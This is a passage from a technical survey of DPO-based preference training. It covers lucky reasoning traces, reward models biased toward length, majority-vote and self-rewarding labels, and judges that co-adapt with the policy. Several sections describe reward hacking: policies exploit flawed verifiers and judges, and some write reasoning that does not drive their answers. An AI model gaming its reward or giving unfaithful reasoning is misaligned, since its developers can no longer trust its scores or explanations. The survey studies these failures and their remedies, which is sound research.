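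Lanchantin and colleagues show that on-policy training can still cause severe forgetting. After further online DPO on chat prompts, their mathematics model scored well below the original model on Math500. Training in the opposite order caused little forgetting. A chat model that was then trained on mathematics scored 54.7% on Math500, and its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 62.8% to 71.9%.

The run that lost mathematical ability used a β of 0.01 and a reward model as its judge, while the other used a β of 0.1, a verifier and a reference model that was updated during training. The weaker penalty may have let the first model drift further, as the KL account predicts, but Lanchantin and colleagues did not report the divergence of either run.

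## When the labels are wrong: hacked judges, self-labelling and lucky answers

The DPO loss treats every label as correct. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out, so they mostly slow training. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer do more harm, because the policy learns to write more answers of that kind, and the judge then marks more of them as preferred.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

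A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a false-positive trace, which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the same reward as a sound one. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives simple examples. One solution finds x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the answer is still right. Another reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the two sixes.

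The ideal rounds with a moving reference described earlier show what training does with such traces. Suppose 25% of a policy's answers to a problem are sound, 5% are lucky and 70% are wrong. At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of each accepted trace against each wrong one by e, or about 2.72.

| Ideal rounds | Sound | Lucky | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 70% |
| 1 | 45% | 9% | 46% |
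| 2 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| 3 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 16% | 4% |

Training raises the probability of lucky and sound traces by the same factor, so lucky traces remain one sixth of the right answers. Measured accuracy rises from 30% to 96%, while the share of all answers that are lucky rises from 5% to 16%.

Lucky traces can also become a larger share of the right answers across a set of problems. Suppose 60% of the traces on an easy problem are sound and 3% are lucky, while on a hard problem 2% are sound and 8% are lucky. Lucky traces then make up 15% of the right answers to the two problems combined. If training brings both problems close to 100% accuracy without changing the mix within each, that figure rises to 42%, because the hard problem, whose right answers are mostly lucky, now supplies about half of the total. Real training may do better, since a valid method is more likely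 than a lucky guess to carry over to other problems.

A verifier can also mark the trace with the worse reasoning as the preferred one. If one trace is sound until a slip in its last line and the other guesses correctly, DPO lowers the probability of the better reasoning. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that answer-only rewards don't account for invalid steps behind right answers or valid steps behind wrong ones. Their reinforcement learning method checks the steps of logical arguments as well as the answers. On six logic benchmarks, it improved on strong baselines by an average of 6.39% with Qwen3 and 5.00% with Llama-3.1. Formal logic suits this approach because each inference is explicit, whereas mathematics solutions in ordinary prose often leave inferences unstated.

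### How common lucky traces are

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning in rollouts from three models that reached the correct answer on a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B flagged 20% to 40% of these rollouts for flaws such as guessing the answer or skipping steps. The true share could be lower, because many of the judge models tested in the paper also flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

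Mang and colleagues had people examine the solutions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with answer-only rewards. Of the 131 flaws they classified, 34 were operations applied without checking that they were valid, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, and 63% of the time for problems with other kinds of flaw. The model may have memorised some answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed. But this evidence is correlational, and other shortcuts could contribute.

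Stronger models produce lucky traces too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had been a false positive, then gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the selection favoured questions that are easy to get right by accident.

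Programs that check code have a similar weakness when their tests miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on an incomplete set of tests with training on a stricter one. In the run with incomplete tests, 8.82% of the rewarded rollouts failed the stricter tests. An audit confirmed that close to half of these were wrong programs. Others were adequate programs that the stricter tests had wrongly rejected, so a stricter verifier can introduce its own errors.

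### Whether training makes them more common

Evidence is mixed on whether training changes the share of lucky traces. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a form of GRPO and found that the share of right answers with flawed traces stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose. In the ideal rounds, the share for a single problem should also stay constant as accuracy rises.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found instead that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily on both easy and hard training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a similar method and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check the reasoning several times. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those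 answers still contained flaws. The two teams' different models or judges could explain the disagreement.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average. Let a be the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, b the chance that an unsound one does, and p the share of sound traces. With large groups, the average advantage (the weight GRPO gives a trace) is

- (1 − p)(a − b)/σ for sound traces
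- −p(a − b)/σ for unsound traces

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound traces therefore become more common whenever a is larger than b.

The theorem puts lucky and wrong traces in the same class, so lucky traces can still spread. In the earlier example, the share of unsound traces falls from 75% to 20% over four rounds, as the theorem predicts, but b rises from 7% to 80% because most of the remaining unsound traces are lucky. Wen and colleagues expect b to fall during training, which would require the policy to learn something about reasoning that the verifier's labels do not directly reward.

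Their results also affect the earlier question of whether training gives a model new abilities. With enough attempts, the untrained model matched or overtook the trained one on pass@k. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions for every k up to 1,024. On easier benchmarks there was little difference. Training can therefore improve reasoning without raising pass@k if many of the untrained model's correct answers were lucky.

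A model may also write correct reasoning without using it to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for the final answer. They cut traces short at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. After training, the answer depended less on the reasoning on 19 tasks, and a separate model was less able to recover the answer from the reasoning alone on 17. In many of these cases, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so using the written steps would have earned little extra reward.

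### Removing lucky traces from the labels

Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect flawed reasoning. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if its reasoning is flawed, and a wrong answer gets −1. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so its treatment of lucky answers, which are right despite flawed reasoning, changes as the model being trained improves. If one rollout in eight is sound, one is lucky and six are wrong, the average is −0.63 and training encourages the lucky one. If six are sound, one is lucky and one is wrong, the average is +0.63 and training discourages the lucky one.

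This schedule reflects their finding that lucky traces can help early in training. When they treated every flawed trace as wrong from the start, the model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary rewards but eventually did better. The adjustable penalty improved results on two mathematics competitions and a general science benchmark. Ding and colleagues did not test the same idea on DPO pairs, but it would be easy to apply. A lucky trace could be the chosen answer when there is no sound one, and the rejected answer otherwise.

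Mang and colleagues instead used a reward model that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a written rubric for each problem, with criteria such as whether each step followed from the last. Miracle steps fell from 175 with answer-only training to 50 with the rubrics. Errors that did not affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

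Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and verified the final solutions, so its verdicts could favour the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues compared those verdicts with human experts' and found no such preference. But their reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained, so a policy trained for longer could still learn to exploit it.

### Reward models and the loss of mathematical ability

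Learned judges can reward features that have little to do with quality. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer during online and semi-online DPO because the reward model favoured length. The usual pairing of the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one can magnify such a bias. If eight answers are equally good but the reward model scores longer ones even slightly higher, the longest is always chosen and the shortest always rejected.

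Lanchantin and colleagues divided reward by length when they chose a checkpoint, to account for differences in length. Their models also improved on benchmarks that adjust for length, so the policy had not simply learned to write longer responses.

The same chat training caused the drops in Math500 scores reported earlier, to 35.0% for the original Llama model and 33.3% for the model already trained on mathematics. Their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult general requests, rose from 27.8 to 50.4 and from 34.9 to 61.2, respectively.

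Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the second drop to the model optimising for the reward model's score. That could mean reward hacking, in which the reward model gives higher scores to the new, worse mathematics answers, or it could mean ordinary forgetting. The improvement on chat benchmarks fits forgetting better, because reward hacking should hurt performance on the task being judged. Still, some chat prompts contain mathematics, and a reward model that rewards presentation over correctness could directly harm the model's mathematics.

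Training on both kinds of prompt at once avoided the drop, but this does not show whether forgetting or hacking had caused it. The mixed run kept the model practising mathematics, which would prevent forgetting, and used a verifier to label the answers, which would prevent hacking. A better test would mix in mathematics problems but have the reward model label the answers. If accuracy held up, forgetting probably caused the original drop. If accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, hacking would be the better explanation.

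### Step scorers and random errors

A scorer that rates individual steps might catch lucky traces, but a policy can exploit its mistakes too. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried using those mistakes as training examples in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, the paper behind the DPO-VP model discussed earlier. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and ranked them by their lowest step score. If k of the eight were correct, any wrong solution ranked in the top k became a rejected answer, paired with the highest-scoring correct one. For example, if three solutions were correct, a wrong solution ranked second would be used as a rejected answer.

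| Average accuracy on four benchmarks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.7 | 49.0 | 25.4 |
| Answer key only | 63.0 | 53.7 | 25.7 |
| Step scorer | 62.8 | 53.9 | 26.4 |
| Step scorer plus highly scored wrong answers | 64.0 | 53.9 | 26.5 |

Adding highly scored wrong answers raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 1.2 points and hardly changed the other two models' scores. The step scorer alone did no better than the answer key on the Qwen model. The extra pairs relied on the key to identify the wrong answers, so the improvement may come from combining the scorer with the key.

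Tu and colleagues also tested random errors by reversing the labels on some of the pairs used to train the step scorer. Accuracy after one round of DPO held up when they reversed a small fraction, but dropped significantly when they reversed more.

A few random errors do little harm, as a simple case shows. Suppose each DPO label has a probability q of being reversed, and the reference matches the current policy, so every pair has the same weight. A reversed pair gives exactly the opposite update, so the average update is 1 − 2q times the correct one. With 10% of the labels reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. At 50%, it is zero. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the reversed labels reached the policy only through the scorer, which could average out some of the errors before DPO began.

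Errors from lucky traces and length bias do not cancel out as random errors do, because they all push in the same direction, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage. A judge that is wrong at random 10% of the time may be safer than one that is wrong 3% of the time in favour of one kind of answer.

### Models that grade their own answers

In a self-rewarding language model, the policy also acts as the judge. It writes several answers to a prompt, grades each one out of five, and trains with DPO on the best and worst. The updated model then repeats the process, so both its answers and its grading can change from round to round.

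In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in this loop gradually become more alike, because the policy's worst answers improve as the policy does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar.

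They connect this to the DPO gradient. As before, g_c and g_r are the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers. The vectors h_c and h_r represent the two answers inside the network. Their theorem states that

‖g_c − g_r‖ ≤ C · ‖h_c − h_r‖

If the two vectors converge and C stays bounded, the difference between the gradients goes to zero. The DPO update is proportional to that difference, so it goes to zero too. But C depends on the pair, and the theorem does not rule out that C grows as the vectors converge.

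In practice, an unreliable judge may be a bigger problem than a vanishing gradient. The Adam optimiser largely rescales small gradients, as explained in the section on training runs, so the model can keep taking full-sized steps. But those steps become less reliable if the judge can no longer tell which answer is better. Suppose the judge's error on each score has a standard deviation of one point. If the true difference between two answers is two points, the judge ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If the difference shrinks ninefold, that falls to 56%.

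Wang and colleagues change how both the chosen and rejected answers are selected. The rejected answer usually comes from the initial model, unless the current model has written a worse one. To find a better chosen answer, they train a temporary model on these pairs, have it write new answers, and grade those with the current model. The best answer found becomes the chosen answer in the round's final DPO run. Because each round involves two DPO runs, they compare two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

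| Llama-3.1-8B | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9 | 8.8 |
| With old rejected answers | 4 | 25.7 | 13.4 |
| With both changes | 2 | 27.9 | 14.6 |

Old rejected answers account for most of the improvement. Ordinary self-rewarding also improved on AlpacaEval in every round, so the loss of contrast weakened training but didn't stop it. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the modified method's length-adjusted win rate was only about 3 points higher than that of ordinary self-rewarding (38.7% versus 35.6%).

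The fix gives up some of the advantages of fresh pairs. The initial model's poor answers become less likely under the current policy as training continues, and squeezing is strongest when training pushes down unlikely answers. Two to four rounds may be too few for this to matter. An outside judge with 13 billion parameters improved both the ordinary and the modified method, which suggests that the model's own judgement was also limiting performance.

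There is little evidence that the method helps with reasoning. On GSM8K, the modified method scored 56.3% and ordinary self-rewarding 55.0%, a difference within the sampling error of a test with 1,319 problems. Neither model was trained specifically on mathematics. With an answer key, the reward gap between right and wrong answers is always the same, so contrast is lost instead when problems stop yielding pairs.

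### Majority votes in place of an answer key

When a problem has no answer key, a model can write several solutions and use its most common final answer as the label. Solutions that reach that answer count as correct. This can work well if the most common answer is usually right, but the reward measures agreement rather than correctness.

Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. With enough rollouts, the wrong answer wins the majority vote. After four ideal rounds of training on these votes at β = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 98% and the correct answer's share falls to 1%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on majority votes drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

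*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, so majority voting is least reliable where a model has most to learn. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked agreement while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems. Agreement rose significantly faster with majority labels than with true answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

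A policy can also learn to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this in a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science problems. At step 846, the model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for a spinning wheel and again answered 0. Every rollout agreed, so the vote gave them all the full reward. Neither DPO nor GRPO would then have any contrast to train on, so the vote could not bring the correct answers back.

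Freezing the labels avoids much of this. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) collected majority answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and used them as a fixed answer key, while the policy continued to write new solutions. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and performance was about the same. The fixed key contained errors, but the policy could not add new ones by changing its answers. The usual advantage of online training therefore does not extend to labels that the policy can influence.

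Other remedies try to identify unreliable votes. *RESTRAIN* (2025) penalises every rollout on a problem if the largest group of matching answers is too small. Plain DPO has no direct equivalent, since it needs a chosen answer, but it could skip those problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers several related safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers are disappearing from the vote, but notes that these methods still depend on the model's own answers. An agreement threshold also cannot catch a wrong answer that most rollouts share, like the one in the example above, which would have 73% of the vote after a single round.

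Majority labels can work even when many of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when they lead to the same training as true labels, focusing on whether the errors share a component across a batch. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions on different problems can largely cancel, but a habit such as answering 0 to everything produces errors that push in the same direction on every problem, so they do not cancel.

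### Judges retrained on the policy's outputs

A fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. One remedy is to retrain it on the policy's latest answers, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

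Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse how this can happen. In their model, the policy is updated to score well with the current judge, then the judge retrains on what the policy wrote. The policy's answers therefore affect its reward twice: through the score they get now, and through the changes they cause in the next judge. The full gradient is

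ordinary policy gradient + effect of the policy's answers on the next judge

Standard training leaves out the second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. Suppose the judge retrains on true quality scores. If it overrates an answer, retraining will lower that answer's score, so a policy that took the future into account would have less reason to write it. A simplified version of their correction makes this explicit:

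corrected reward = r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

Here r is the judge's score, U is the true quality, ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the judge's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the judge scores an answer 8 but its true quality is 5, and γ = 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² = 2, the corrected reward is 7.4, so the answer would lose to an accurately judged one with a true quality of 7.5.

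Without the correction, the policy keeps moving towards answers the judge overrates. Retraining the judge may not fix those errors, because a judge with too little capacity may be unable to represent true quality everywhere, so correcting one error can create another. In a ten-dimensional simulation where the judge learned from true quality scores, the standard method at first approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Collapse was especially likely with a small judge, and a larger one substantially improved the standard method.

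The experiment with language models used Llama-3.2-1B and a judge with only its final layer trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers and trained to imitate the best one. Iterative DPO with a reward model selects its chosen answers in much the same way, so the correction could apply there too, although this experiment did not use DPO.

On 817 questions, a judge model preferred the corrected method 440 times and the standard one 256 times, with 121 ties. That version needed the true preferences to calculate the correction. A practical version, which estimates the judge's errors from how its scores changed after the last update, won 242 times and lost 201, with 374 ties. These results show that the correction can produce a better model, but they do not by themselves show that the standard method had collapsed.

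Retraining a judge can also work without any such correction. Tu and colleagues retrained their step scorer in each of three rounds, using labels from the larger DeepSeek-V3 on the policy's latest solutions. The policy's average accuracy rose from 62.7% to 65.8%, and the scorer got better at finding errors in an independent test. Its labels came from outside the training loop, and the scorer was a full 7-billion-parameter model, so it had much more capacity to learn than the judge in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later decline.

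## What published model recipes use

Developers change many things at once when they build a model for release. Their technical reports can show that a method worked at scale as part of a larger recipe, but they rarely show that it caused the final scores, because that requires a comparison run without the method. Most of the evidence comes from developers who release their weights. The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish little about whether they use DPO or who writes their preference pairs.

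### Early recipes

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori et al., 2024) describes iterative DPO with human labels over six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared answers from recent versions of the model, and Meta ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, which matched the current policy more closely. Meta also added an NLL term to the loss, as Pang and colleagues had done. It chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

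*Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) set the order that many open recipes still follow: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The answers in the DPO pairs came from both a pool of other models and the fine-tuned Tülu model itself, and GPT-4o judged them. The pairs stayed fixed during training. Adding the model's own answers gave better results than using only other models' answers. On MATH, most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

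### Fixed pairs in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also developed Tülu 3, took the opposite approach for its reasoning models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Qwen3-32B generated the chosen trace for each of 200,000 prompts and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one, so none of the traces came from the policy. Ai2 then trained the policy with DPO for one pass over this fixed set. This is possible because DPO does not depend on how the answers are generated, as Lanchantin and colleagues note.

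The larger model's trace was always the chosen one, so no judge compared the two. The two Qwen models solve 71.0% and 15.2% of AIME 2025 problems, which allows a rough estimate of how good such labels might be. If their successes were independent, about 60% of pairs on problems of this difficulty would have a right chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, and about 4% would have the reverse. In the other 35%, both answers would be right or both wrong, so DPO could learn only from differences in the reasoning or style.

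Ai2 chose this design because the earlier Tülu recipe needed a varied pool of models to write answers, and few models had openly available reasoning traces. Fixed pairs also avoid the compute needed for sampling during training. In the later reinforcement learning stage, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter run used about 14 times as much compute for generating them as for training.

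The scores after each stage show where the improvements appeared.

| Accuracy or score (%) | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

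Most of the improvement on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench came from DPO, while most of the improvement on OMEGA came from reinforcement learning. DPO made both models slightly worse at following precise instructions, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. DPO's share of the total improvement also depends on how long reinforcement learning runs. Ai2 later extended the 32-billion-parameter model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 72.5% to 78.1%.

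To test whether reinforcement learning could produce the same gains without DPO, Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each stage alone and with both. The average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. The two gains were nearly additive, although each score comes from one evaluation run and reinforcement learning lasted only 1,000 steps.

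DPO lowered the model's entropy but raised pass@k on AIME for every k up to 32. In the DPO-VP test described earlier, training on pairs the model wrote itself hardly changed pass@8. The difference may arise because a stronger model's traces can contain methods that the policy would almost never sample.

### Whether a contrast can teach a stronger model

Ai2 based its pairs on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The trained models matched Tülu 3, which relied on much stronger models for its preference data.

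As a simplified example, suppose a single number measures the quality of reasoning, and the chosen answer scores 6, the rejected one 2 and the policy's own answers 8. Imitating the chosen answer would pull the policy down towards 6, but DPO pushes it in the direction from 2 to 6, which may carry it past 8. This works only if the features that separate poor answers from average ones also separate good answers from better ones. If the weakest model fails mainly through arithmetic slips that the policy no longer makes, the policy learns little from the contrast.

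Ai2 tested part of the idea on a development version of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Model | Average over ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, writer of the chosen traces | 83.2 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, writer of the rejected traces | 35.1 | 15.2 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before DPO | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| After imitating the chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
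| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen traces made it worse on every benchmark, while DPO with the same chosen traces improved its average score. This is good evidence that learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected traces can help when imitation no longer does. But it does not show that two weaker models can teach a stronger one to reason, because Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen traces, outscored the Olmo model on all ten benchmarks. A direct test would use chosen traces from a model that reasons less well than the one being trained. Ai2 suspects that imitation failed because the chosen traces were worse than those the model had already learned from, but the scores in the table don't establish this.

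Fixed pairs of this kind also risk the squeezing effect that Ren described, because the policy probably assigns low likelihood to traces from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Ai2 found that stopping early was important for good results, and it also tuned the dataset size. The need to stop early fits Ren's account, but it would also fit other forms of overtraining.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a second test of the 7-billion-parameter version of Ai2's dataset, with less favourable results. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. At first, DPO converged but left the model less accurate than it was after fine-tuning. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which has no router.

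The developers suspected that the problem came from two mechanisms that balance the load across the subnetworks, because their settings suited the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched both off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning. This result is weaker than the gains on mathematics and code in *Olmo 3*, so the same pairs can affect another model quite differently.

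### Online DPO in a large open model

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss AI Initiative trained its open multimodal models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning first and online DPO afterwards. At every DPO step, the current 8-billion-parameter policy generated 12 answers to each prompt. Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness, and DPO used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as the training pair. One pass over 242,688 prompts required about 2.9 million answers and took less than 12 hours on 24 computing nodes, eight of which ran Qwen.

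In a separate test, the developers applied offline and online DPO directly to the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning.

| Training of the 8B model | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

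Both benchmarks check whether answers follow precise instructions. Online DPO almost matched reinforcement learning, even though its judge scored general helpfulness and the reinforcement learning run used programs that checked each constraint. Offline DPO helped much less, but 24 other models had written its answers, and a larger judge had scored them on four qualities instead of one. The gap between online and offline DPO therefore reflects who wrote the answers and how they were labelled, as well as how fresh they were.

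Online DPO alone did not work on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose answers became short and brittle. The developers fixed this by running offline DPO on the pairs from the 24 other models before online DPO. This may have helped because a policy that writes mostly short answers rarely produces a good long one for the judge to choose, while the outside pairs supply examples. After both stages, the average answer had grown from 253 to 495 tokens, and the AlpacaEval score had risen from 25.9 to 59.4. Scores on the two instruction benchmarks stayed within a point of their earlier values.

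The offline stage used a β of 25 and the online stage used 0.1, but the two numbers are on different scales because the offline loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. For 500-token answers, a β of 25 is equivalent to 0.05 in the ordinary DPO loss.

The developers switched off the models' thinking mode during both preference stages, so neither stage used reasoning traces. The training still improved scores when they switched thinking mode back on for testing, by an average of 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger one. Preference training on direct answers can therefore carry over to reasoning, but the results are little evidence of how well online DPO works on the traces themselves.

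Renewing the pairs less often may also help. In an ablation in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), iterative DPO averaged 61.01 on an in-house visual benchmark, compared with 59.27 for single-stage DPO. One of the paper's data-selection rules made a larger difference, raising the average from 58.36 to 61.01.

### Self-written pairs for specialised tasks

Several smaller projects in 2026 built pairs from the policy's own answers. Qian, Su and colleagues taught a vision-language model to check and correct its reasoning about images (*SVSR*). Huang, Liu and colleagues tried to show that a model can improve without an answer key or a judge (*G-Zero*). Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a safety filter that classifies requests and replies (*DT-Guard*). Jang, Yeom and colleagues taught a model that writes database queries to reason only when a question needs it (*Learning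 When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*).

| Project | Who writes the answers | When | Which answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | The current policy, with some outside pairs | At intervals during training | The one a larger model ranks higher |
| Huang and colleagues | The current policy, with and without a hint | Each round | The one written with the hint |
| Liu and colleagues | The policy after fine-tuning | Once | The one that matches the known safety label |
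| Jang and colleagues | The policy after fine-tuning | Once | Usually a correct one, from the mode that succeeds more often |

**Image reasoning.** Qian and colleagues chose semi-online DPO because, as the policy changes, fixed pairs become less relevant to its current weaknesses. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and first fine-tuned it on 5,000 solutions that included checks and corrections. In the DPO stage, a larger model ranked new solutions by the correctness of their answers, their logic and the quality of their checks.

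The average over six benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 62.5 in this stage. MM-Vet accounts for more than half of that improvement, and the score on science diagrams fell by 2.4 points. But the model got better at correcting itself. The share of wrong answers it changed to right ones rose from 16.8% to 23.1%, and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 5.3% to 2.9%.

Qian and colleagues also report that semi-online DPO worked better than offline DPO, but they give no scores for the offline version. They describe the last stage as GRPO in their appendix, so it is unclear which method produced the results. Their report is therefore weak evidence for refreshing the pairs.

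Liu and colleagues used DPO only where the policy could supply both responses in a pair. Their 4-billion-parameter model labeled each training case three times. They skipped cases it got right every time, used supervised fine-tuning for those it always got wrong, and built DPO pairs from those with mixed results, since the model could already reach the right label but did so inconsistently.

The sorting is approximate because the model gets only three attempts at each case. A case that it gets right 30% of the time has a 34% chance of three failures, which would send it to fine-tuning instead of DPO. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed threats and false alarms, still rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after fine-tuning on the failures and to 0.878 after DPO. None of the reported variants fine-tuned the model on the mixed cases instead of using DPO, so extra training on those cases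 could explain part of the DPO gain.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) found a similar gain in reliability on formal logic problems. The fine-tuned and DPO versions of a 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved only 25 more, and the fine-tuned version alone solved another eight. At 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the rate of verified correct solutions by 4.6 percentage points.

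**Hints in place of a judge.** In G-Zero, one model writes a question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers the question with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer even when it sees only the question. A measure called Hint-δ tracks how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original answer:

δ = average over tokens of [log π(token | question) − log π(token | question, hint)]

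Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the answer. In the first round's training pairs for Qwen3-8B-Base, δ averaged around 0.05, so the hint made a typical token of the unhinted answer about 5% less likely. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write questions and hints with a high δ, on the theory that these expose gaps in the generator's knowledge. The DPO stage keeps only the pairs in the lower half of the δ range, because a very different answer could destabilise training.

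Huang and colleagues give two reasons for choosing DPO over reinforcement learning with a reward model. First, both answers come from the same model in matched conditions, which suits a loss based on pairs. Second, the hint determines which answer is preferred, so a separate reward model would only introduce errors. But the method doesn't check that the hinted answer is better. Their theorem accounts for wrong labels with an error term that grows with the noise they cause. The chosen answers are also slightly off-policy, because the model wrote them with information it won't have in use.

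After two rounds, the average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores in each average come from versions of the same instruction benchmark. The Qwen model improved from 7.2% to 12.4% on AIME 2025. R-Zero, an earlier method that uses majority votes, reached 13.3% but scored worse on general instructions.

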